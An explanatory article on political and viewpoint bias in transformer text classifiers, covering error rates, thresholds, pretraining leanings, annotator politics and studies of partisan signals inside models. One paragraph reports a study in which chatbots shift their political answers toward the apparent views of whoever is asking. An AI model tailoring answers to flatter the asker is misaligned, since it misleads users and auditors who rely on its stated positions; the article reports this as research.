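# Bias in transformer text classifiers applied to political and contested speech

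## How text classifiers decide, and which errors count as bias

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", usually by computing a score first. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and political scientists use them to sort more articles and posts than anyone could read. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals. Most classifiers in current research are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. All classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes become a political matter when they affect one viewpoint more than another, for example when a classifier flags acceptable posts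 against a war more often than acceptable posts in favour of it.

The labels depend on the task. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the free scoring service Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Researchers often don't distinguish the two. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found some that asked about hate speech or political incivility but measured toxicity, without mentioning the difference.

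Misinformation classifiers label claims as false or misleading, which depends on facts outside the text. Sentiment classifiers label the feeling in a text as positive or negative, stance classifiers label its position toward a named target (for, against or neither), and ideology classifiers place it on a scale such as left, centre and right. Sentiment is a poor proxy for stance. For example, "It is a disgrace that the court struck down this law" expresses negative sentiment but supports the law.

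### From text to score

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the 2018 Google model that set the pattern for this kind of classifier, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The model adds information about position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

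The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design, and its central step is self-attention. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It multiplies the token's query with every token's key to get a measure of relevance, turns those measures into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

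Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. This is how "not" can change the vector for "support" in "I do not support the strike".

For classification, BERT puts a special marker in front of every text. The marker's vector after the last layer, 768 numbers long in the smaller version, represents the whole text. An added layer multiplies this vector h by a table of weights W to get a raw number for each label, and softmax turns the raw numbers into probabilities. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the probability of label c as p(c | h) = softmax(Wh). If the raw numbers are 2.0 for "violating" and 0.5 for "acceptable", the probability of a violation is about 0.82. The added layer's only input is this vector, so if a post that uses a slur and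 a post that quotes the slur to condemn it have nearly the same vector, they will get nearly the same score.

The weights come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large body of unlabelled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Their text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on labelled examples of one task, which adjusts all the weights, including the pretrained ones, to make the correct label more probable. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. Anyone who starts from the pretrained BERT can reproduce each of the paper's results in an hour or less on a single Google Cloud processor unit.

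Much of the research on political text uses RoBERTa, which improves on BERT by training longer and on ten times as much text (Liu, Ott and colleagues, *RoBERTa*, 2019). Fine-tuning starts from weights that already hold associations from pretraining, so a slant in the finished classifier can come from either stage, and the classifier's scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### From score to decision

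To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold, the value above which the system flags a text. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the comment software Talk, describes a typical arrangement. Talk gets a toxicity score from Perspective API and uses a default threshold of 0.8. If a commenter's draft scores higher, Talk warns them and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk holds it back and sends it to a moderator.

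For a given model, lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts, and raising it does the reverse.

Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Even if 0.8 did mean an 80% chance on evenly split text, the same score would mean a chance of about 17% in a stream where only 5% of comments are toxic. They also found that researchers chose their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but a decade of findings depends on its scores.

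### Classifiers that take their rules from a prompt

A prompted classifier is a large language model that is given written instructions instead of being trained on the task. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older approach, in which a company turns its policy into guidelines, annotators use them to label a large set of examples, and a model is trained on those labels. With a prompted classifier, the policy goes into the prompt along with the post, and the company can change a rule by editing a sentence.

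Large language models can use the same arithmetic for the final decision. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) join the instruction, the policy and the content into one input q and flag the content when P(violation | q) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Moving the threshold changes little when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, which puts the label's probability close to 0 or 1. The Meta team partly fixed this by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaging the results.

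Their prompt template also has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country and follower count. Perspective scored a short text with no information about who wrote it. Information about the writer can help a model tell a reclaimed slur from an attack, but it also lets the model treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them.

Prompts are sensitive to wording and formatting in a way that a trained classifier's guidelines are not. Palla and colleagues point to evidence that using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitalisation, can shift a model's answers, and according to *Case as Judge* (2026), minor rewording of a policy can change the decision on the same post. Neumann and colleagues explain that instructions from the company that built the model also take priority over a moderator's prompt. An outsider could in principle check a fine-tuned classifier's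 labelled dataset for slant, but a prompted classifier has no such dataset for the task. What it treats as "hateful" depends on the policy text and on everything in its earlier training.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe the mistakes of a classifier that flags violations. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of violating texts that it misses. Both rates depend on reference labels, which people usually assign, so what counts as an error depends on someone's judgement.

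Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 posts, of which 9,000 express view A and 1,000 express view B. In each group, 5% of posts break the rules. The classifier misses 20% of the violations in each group, but its false positive rate is 2% for A and 10% for B.

| | View A | View B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Violating posts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Violations caught | 360 | 40 | 400 |
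| Violations missed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 171 | 95 | 266 |
| Total flags | 531 | 135 | 666 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 32% | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 89.5% | 96.3% |

Overall accuracy is 96.3%, but 95 of the 135 flags on posts expressing view B are wrong, compared with 171 of the 531 flags on posts expressing view A. A person with view B who writes twenty acceptable posts can expect two wrongful flags, while a person with view A can expect fewer than one.

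Accuracy hides this because most posts are acceptable. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a set of comments that is 90% non-toxic, on which a classifier that never flags anything is 90% accurate but useless. In the example here, such a classifier would be 95% accurate. Cutting B's false positive rate to 2% would keep 76 people's posts from being wrongly flagged, but would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

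The share of flags that are wrong is also an imperfect measure, since it depends on how many posts break the rules. If 20% of the B posts were violations and both error rates stayed the same, only a third of the flags on B would be wrong, about the same as for A. But an acceptable post with view B would still be five times as likely to be flagged as one with view A. Conflicts like this are one reason fairness has several formal definitions.

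Systematic misclassification is error that correlates with a group or viewpoint and does not average out. Suppose a stance classifier labels 1,000 posts, 500 supporting a policy and 500 opposing it, and gets 10% of them backwards. If it reverses 50 on each side, the totals are still 500 and 500. If it reverses 75 opposing posts and 25 supporting ones, accuracy is still 90%, but the totals become 550 supporting and 450 opposing. Collecting a million posts would not help, because the gap would grow in proportion to the sample.

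The direction of an error also matters. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, Chatterjee and Bauer (2026) distinguish reversals, which assign a text to the side it opposes, from milder mistakes such as calling a left-leaning article centrist. They use "erasure" for a classifier's failure to mark bias that human annotators had marked. The term also fits the error a stance classifier makes when it labels a clear position as "neither", which leaves a person out of their own side's count rather than adding them to the other side's, as a reversal would.

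### Target, style and viewpoint

A classifier's errors can vary with who a text is about, how its author writes, or what its author believes. These are separate faults, although people often cite studies of one as evidence for another.

Bias by target group often starts with an imbalance in the training data. Ashktorab and colleagues explain that if the word "gay" appears more often in toxic comments than elsewhere, the model learns to associate the word itself with toxicity. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Bias by dialect or style depends on how the speaker writes, whatever the subject. Chatterjee and Bauer cite earlier work on hate-speech systems that mistake features of a dialect for toxicity. A classifier shows bias by viewpoint when it treats texts with the same target and style differently because of the position they take.

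Suppose a platform's rules allow both "Gay couples should be free to adopt" and "Gay couples should not be free to adopt". If a classifier flags both because of the word "gay", it is biased by target group but treats the two opinions alike. If it flags only one, it is biased by viewpoint. To detect viewpoint bias, a tester has to compare the classifier's results on the two sentences. An identity-controlled test swaps in the name of another group, so it tests for target-group bias instead.

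In practice the faults overlap. If supporters of a cause name the group more often than opponents do, a classifier that reacts only to the name will still flag more of the supporters' acceptable posts. The supporters would have good reason to complain about this gap between viewpoints, but fixing it would require changing how the classifier responds to the name, and a search for political opinions inside the model might find nothing.

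### What makes a viewpoint a minority one

"Minority viewpoint" can mean that few people hold the view, that the people who hold it lack power, or that it is rare in the training data. Most South Africans opposed apartheid, but they were shut out of government. The supporters of an unpopular military regime may be few but still run the country.

How often a view appears in a model's training data does not track how many people hold it or how much power they have. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on five English-language sources: books, Wikipedia, 63 million news articles from September 2016 to February 2019, web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, and a set of story-like web text. A view held by most people in a country can be scarce in this data if they argue about it in a language other than English. A movement that began in 2020 is missing, however many people joined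 it. A small group may be well represented if it writes a lot of popular English prose.

Each sense matters for a different reason. Small numbers make errors easy to overlook. If view A in the example had the 10% false positive rate and view B the 2%, overall accuracy would drop to 90.3%, which somebody would notice. Power affects who writes the rules and who can get a wrong decision reversed. Rarity in the training data affects what the model can represent at all. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites several studies in which language models exaggerate the common perspectives in their training data and drop the less frequent ones. That concern is mainly about generated text, and it leaves open whether the labels models assign are skewed the same way.

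## Political leanings acquired in pretraining

Slanted pretraining text could bias a classifier even if its fine-tuning data is balanced. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They trained copies of RoBERTa further on left-leaning or right-leaning text, fine-tuned each copy in the same way to detect hate speech or misinformation, and compared their mistakes. Later researchers have built on this experiment or disputed it.

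### Moving RoBERTa left and right

The partisan text came from news and Reddit. The news articles came from outlets that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, places on the left, in the centre or on the right. The Reddit posts came from lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums, with non-political forums as the centre. This gave six collections of roughly equal size. Feng and colleagues removed posts that a hate speech classifier flagged, so any effect would have to come from text that wasn't overtly hateful.

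To see whether the training had changed the model's political leaning, the researchers gave it the political compass test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." People answer on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The quiz turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each between −10 and 10.

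RoBERTa can't hold a conversation but can predict missing words, so Feng and colleagues had it respond to each statement by filling in the blank in "I ___ with this statement." They took the ten most probable words for the blank and separately added up the probabilities of the positive ones ("agree", "support", "endorse") and the negative ones ("disagree", "oppose", "deny"). The larger total decided the answer, and a gap of more than 0.3 made it strong agreement or disagreement. Totals of 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative would count as agreement, and 0.7 and 0.3 as strong agreement.

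The extra training mostly moved the model in the expected direction. The biggest change came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes.

### The errors after fine-tuning

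Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the ordinary RoBERTa and four partisan versions (news-left, Reddit-left, news-right and Reddit-right) on the same data with the same settings. They used two hate speech datasets of about 160,000 and 277,000 texts, labelled with the group each text attacks, and about 30,000 items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled with their news source.

Overall performance on hate speech detection barely changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on violating texts and on acceptable ones, was 88.74% for ordinary RoBERTa on the smaller dataset and between 88.34% and 88.78% for the partisan versions. Performance on misinformation detection fell more, from 88.80% to 86.01% for the Reddit-right version.

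The differences by target group were somewhat larger. These are the accuracy figures for six of the ten groups:

| Target of the text | News-left | Reddit-left | News-right | Reddit-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
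| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The Reddit-right classifier performed worst of the four on hate speech against men, and the widest gap in the breakdown, 3.2 points, is between the two right-leaning classifiers on that same category.

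The breakdown also has no error bars. The overall hate speech scores have margins of 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the scores for single groups should vary more because they are based on fewer texts. A gap of 1.9 points on hate against Black people, in the same direction for both kinds of source, is probably real. I would not put much weight on the smaller gaps.

The Reddit-right classifier was less accurate than the news-left classifier mainly because it flagged too many acceptable texts, according to the precision and recall figures in the paper's appendix. Recall is the share of violating texts that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. For hate against Black people, the news-left classifier had a recall of 84.67% and a precision of 82.44%, while the Reddit-right classifier had 87.39% and 76.37%. So for every 100 hateful texts, the news-left classifier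 would catch about 85 and wrongly flag 18 acceptable ones, while the Reddit-right classifier would catch 87 and wrongly flag 27. Lowering a classifier's threshold has a similar effect. The Reddit-right classifier had the higher recall for nine of the ten groups. The exception was hate against Asians, and in one of the paper's examples, both right-leaning classifiers missed a text complaining about "race mixing with asians".

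In misinformation detection, Feng and colleagues report that left-leaning classifiers were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while right-leaning classifiers did the opposite. The samples for some outlets seem very small. The news-left classifier's accuracy on *National Review* was 96.30%, which matches 26 correct answers out of 27. If the sample was 27 articles, a single article would change the figure by almost four points.

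None of these numbers measure bias based on the speaker's viewpoint. Acceptable posts for and against affirmative action could both be counted in the row for Black people, and the row would not show which side's posts the classifier flags more often. The news source is a closer proxy for viewpoint, but outlets print claims by people they disagree with.

Feng and colleagues also combined partisan classifiers with different leanings into an ensemble. Its balanced accuracy was 90.21% on the smaller hate speech dataset, against 88.78% for the best single partisan model, and 90.88% on misinformation, against 88.61%. However, they compared the ensemble only with single models, and combining several models usually raises accuracy even when they have no political differences. A comparison with an ensemble of four copies trained on the same kind of text would have shown how much of the gain comes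 from political variety. The ensemble results also have no breakdown by group, so they do not show whether its errors are fairer.

### Can a quiz measure a model's politics?

The compass scores are the weakest part of the experiment. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the quiz's hidden scoring rules in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a model that scores near the centre may be moderate or may be ignoring what the statements say.

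By their figures, scores from random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social scale. The 14 existing models that Feng and colleagues tested were on average only 0.87 points from the centre on economic issues, which is well within one standard deviation. The average shift of 0.64 points that news text caused in RoBERTa's social score is also well within one standard deviation, but the six-point shift from left-leaning Reddit text is far outside it.

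The wording of the prompt also greatly affects the results. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 different ways. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has only gone through pretraining, came out moderately left-wing when they asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when they wrote "Please respond to the provided statement", which is close to the wording Feng and colleagues used. Faulborn and colleagues also criticize the quiz itself because nobody has documented how it was developed or tested, and because it includes loaded statements and one about astrology. They found that it exaggerated the leanings of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with questions from the World Values Survey, an established international survey. But the quiz and the survey questions ranked the models fairly similarly, and Faulborn and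 colleagues say their criticism does not discredit the earlier research.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning shifts a model's score, but that politically rich text and neutral text do not shift it differently. Some of the movement Feng and colleagues measured in the RoBERTa experiment could therefore come from the additional training itself. That training is unlikely to explain all of the movement, because left-leaning and right-leaning text generally moved the models in opposite directions.

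With chatbots, the answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default. On 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the prompt began by identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, this dropped to 14–43%. Identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat shifted the answers the other way by about an eighth as much. One reason for the difference may be that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the default asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

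These criticisms undermine the explanation that the four RoBERTa classifiers erred because they had acquired a left-wing or right-wing outlook. The classifiers still made different mistakes after learning from different text, whatever the quiz measured. The criticisms also make it risky to use a chatbot's quiz score to predict how it will label posts. Even when Debevc and colleagues told models to take on a political persona, the persona had a modest effect on hate speech detection compared with model size and target group.

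### Whose texts models find hard to predict

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid questionnaires altogether. They measure how well a model predicts what each party's politicians actually say and write. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives P(t), the probability of the whole text t. For a text of L tokens, perplexity is

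PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Models split text into tokens differently, so Lerner and Yvon also use bits per character, which divides −log₂ P(t) by the number of characters rather than tokens.

Text length could distort the comparison. The further a model gets into a text, the more context it has for predicting what comes next, so long texts score better per character. A party that writes long sentences would look easier to predict whatever its politics. To prevent this, Lerner and Yvon sorted the texts into 100 length ranges and sampled from them so that the parties in each language had similar mixes of text lengths.

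They tested five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant. In each of ten languages, they ranked five party families by how easy their manifestos were to predict, measured in bits per character. The easiest family got 4 points and the hardest got 0, so each family would average 2.0 if a model treated them all alike.

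| Party family | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.8–2.2 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.6–1.9 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–2.6 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.7 | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist and radical-right manifestos were the hardest to predict for every model, and social democratic manifestos were the easiest for nearly every model. Instruction tuning hardly changed this ranking, which suggests that the differences come from pretraining.

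Conservative parties' texts were easier to predict than those of socialist and liberal parties, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the left. It is also less consistent outside manifestos. In Portugal, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 141 bits for a manifesto text from the far-right party Chega and 117 for one from the Socialist Party. In parliamentary debates, however, Livre, a green party of the left, and the conservative CDS were slightly harder for the same model to predict than Chega. In the European Parliament speeches that Lerner and Yvon used, which date from 2009 to 2011, the two big mainstream groups had the lowest perplexity. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group, was almost level with them, while the Greens had much higher perplexity.

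Lerner and Yvon showed a link between perplexity and performance only for translation. Across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, higher perplexity went with worse translations, with rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.88 on one of their two quality measures. A model that predicts a party's language badly would plausibly also classify it badly, because it has learned less about how the party uses words. But classification could work differently. Unusual slogans raise perplexity but can also make it easier to tell which side a text is on, and a model can predict a speech very well and still label it hateful.

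The training data is the most obvious possible source of these models' leanings, but Lerner and Yvon had no access to it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines English training data for other models and, according to Lerner and Yvon's summary, finds that most of it leans left. The method is partly circular because a language model sorted the data into left, neutral and right, and any slant in that model will affect the count. The model was instructed to look for partisan vocabulary, such as "estate tax" as a sign of the left and "death tax" as a sign of the right.

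### A partisan direction inside Llama

A text's politics can affect its label only if the model represents them in some form. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and recorded its internal vectors at each of its 32 layers. For each layer, Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the vectors that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. A tweet's partisan score is s = h · w, where h is its vector and w is that direction.

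At layer 18, the probe's AUC on tweets it had not trained on was 0.935, meaning that it would score a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many of the tweets have no political content, but the model represents more about the author's party than its answers reflect.

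The direction also affects what the model writes. When Tam pushed the vectors to the left along it, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer healthcare system. Pushing them to the right produced a continuation describing the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers. Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral, so the model probably stores partisan information elsewhere too.

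A companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared this model with its base version on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model often continued them in a partisan voice, and its scores along the direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.25. The instruction-tuned model gave balanced summaries, and its scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam concludes that the later training compresses the partisan signal without removing it. One weakness is that the probe learned its direction from the instruction-tuned model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right. The balanced summaries also led Tam to suggest that quizzes may create some of the left lean they measure, because they force a model to choose a side when it would otherwise describe both.

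Tam's result shows how a viewpoint bias could arise, although Tam didn't test any classifier's errors. If most of the posts labelled hateful in a fine-tuning dataset come from one party's supporters, the model can use the signal it already has for party as a shortcut, and may then flag that party's acceptable posts too.

### How much survives fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) give good reason to doubt that pretraining matters much for the finished classifier. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, they tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that biases in a pretrained model carry over into the task after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and to predict people's occupations from online biographies.

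For the toxicity task, they first measured how negatively the pretrained model completed sentences about 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Then, before fine-tuning, they either added random noise to the model's word vectors or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. This drastically changed the model's initial associations, but the finished classifiers still had much the same biases. The typical bias shrank a little, but the largest ones, such as the bias against the word "gay", did not. For the occupation task, they also used an algorithm that removes gender associations from the word vectors. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she".

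The fine-tuning data explained more of the difference in false positive rates between identity terms than the pretrained model did. When the pretrained model's associations with a term were one standard deviation more negative, the false positive rate for comments containing that term was 3.7% higher. The rate was 6.3% higher when the term appeared 10% more often in toxic comments in the fine-tuning data.

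Steed and colleagues' results can be reconciled with the partisan RoBERTa experiment. Feng and colleagues held the fine-tuning data constant, so only pretraining could make their classifiers differ, and the differences by target group were mostly below two points. Pretraining can have an effect of that size even if the labels have a much larger one. Steed and colleagues also studied identity terms and pronouns, not political leanings, so their results don't settle how partisan associations carry over.

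Pretraining had a stronger influence when the fine-tuning data did not mention the identity terms being tested. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of these terms from the toxicity data, the pretrained classifier's biases stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new patterns. Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. The pretrained model had apparently learned from the web that "gay" often appears in insults, and it applied this even though the word was absent from the fine-tuning data. If political language works the same way, pretraining should matter most for movements and causes that the labelled examples rarely mention. It should also matter more for a prompted classifier, which has no labelled examples to override what it learned in pretraining.

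## Training labels and the politics of the people who give them

In Steed and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning data explained more of a classifier's bias than pretraining did. The people who label this data may be crowdworkers, students or hired experts. Their labels for disputed texts depend partly on their own politics, and the usual way of combining the labels hides the disagreement.

### From five opinions to one label

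Researchers usually collect several annotators' judgements of each text and keep the majority answer. Suppose five annotators label harsh posts about a strike as "hostile" or "not hostile". Three support the strike and consider attacks on the strikers hostile but attacks on the employer fair comment. The other two hold the opposite view.

| | Votes for "hostile" | Label after the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
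| Posts attacking the strikers | 3 of 5 | Hostile |
| Posts attacking the employer | 2 of 5 | Not hostile |

The votes differ by 20 percentage points between the two kinds of post, but the labels differ by 100.

Fine-tuning then treats each label as certain. For a post labelled "hostile", the training penalty is −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for "hostile". The penalty reaches zero only at p = 1, so training pushes p towards 1. If the researchers trained the classifier on all five votes instead, three for "hostile" and two against, the average penalty would be −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first classifier would flag the post.

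Testing won't reveal the annotators' bias if they also label the test posts. If they flag every attack on the strikers and no attack on the employer, a classifier that does the same would be 100% accurate against their labels, with a false positive rate of zero for both sides.

Large projects often draw different annotators for each text, which softens the effect. If 60% of the pool hold a view and each text gets five random annotators, people with that view will be in the majority on about 68% of texts. A view that 20% of the pool hold will prevail on only about 6%. Asking more people per text reduces careless mistakes but increases the larger group's advantage. With 25 annotators per text, the 60% would be in the majority on about 85% of texts.

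### Annotators' beliefs and their ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly ratings depend on the raters' beliefs. They recruited 641 Americans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative. Everyone rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The participants also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including traditionalism and racist beliefs.

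These are the correlations between some of the annotators' traits and their ratings. A dash means that the researchers found no significant link.

| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative leaning | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
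| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

The correlation of −0.44 means political leaning accounts for about 19% of the variation in people's ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. The figures for African American English are very small, and the one for conservatives fell just short of statistical significance.

A second study was closer to how researchers usually build datasets. It had 571 posts and 173 annotators, and each post received ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially posts that contained a reclaimed slur. The annotators' race made no significant difference to these ratings. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but Sap and colleagues do not report a significant link between political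 leaning and ratings of those posts.

The questionnaire on racist beliefs partly overlaps with the posts. It measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one post includes the claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist, so a strong correlation is unsurprising, but it does show how a political belief can end up in a label. The researchers also decided which posts counted as anti-Black, including one that reads "Where is white history month?", which some annotators would call a political complaint. The correlations show that the two camps disagree, but someone still has to judge which camp's ratings are wrong.

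Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinions and gave no definition of racism. As they point out, many hate speech datasets come with detailed labeling rules, which could reduce the variation in labels.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective API's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts with annotators' racism ratings. The scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Sap and colleagues take this as a sign that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of such posts, but the evidence is thin. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.056). A correlation also shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so Perspective could score every anti-Black post high and still get the same result. Sap and colleagues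 themselves call this part a pilot study.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete only one of them. Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats of accepting unequal treatment, while Republicans did not differ significantly from Democrats, so the differences did not run steadily from left to right. Classifiers trained on the answers of different groups of annotators made different predictions. But a classifier trained on one group's answers was usually no better than the others at predicting that group's answers, so hiring annotators from a group doesn't guarantee a classifier that reflects the group's views.

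### Party names as a cue

Annotators also react to who seems to be speaking. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) had ten coders each code 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names to the statements at random and left some without a name. Because the names were random, any systematic difference in how statements were coded between parties had to come from the coders.

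Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' name. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. According to the abstract, coders were less likely to choose "anti-immigration" if the statement carried the name of the populist radical right party, the opposite of what the party's reputation would suggest. Perhaps they expected harsher language from such a party and found the statement mild by comparison. The results also suggest that coders relied on the party name when a statement was ambiguous.

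This is closer to viewpoint bias than anything in Sap and colleagues' study, because the words stayed the same and only the supposed speaker changed. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tests whether party names affect language models in the same way. Hiding the author's name from annotators would remove this cue, but not when the text itself names a politician.

### Party differences in a Polish sentiment model

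Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, found party differences in a model their own laboratory had built, a Polish version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to score how positive or negative a text is. The data came from 10,000 emotional social media posts by journalists, politicians, campaign groups and ordinary users. Twenty psychology students rated the posts, with five students per post. On texts outside the training data, the model's scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' ratings.

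The researchers then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. A name by itself should be neither positive nor negative, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100. To see how far party explained this, Plisiecki and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = baseline + party effect + gender effect

The baseline was a male politician from United Right, the right-wing ruling coalition. The analysis gave more weight to politicians who appeared more often in the training data and excluded two who never appeared, which left 22 observations. With gender held constant, the names of opposition politicians scored between 3.0 and 6.2 points higher than those of ruling coalition politicians. In political sentences, the gap was 2.3 to 2.7 points.

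An error of a few points matters little for a single post, but because it is systematic, it would distort any comparison of how positively people write about the parties.

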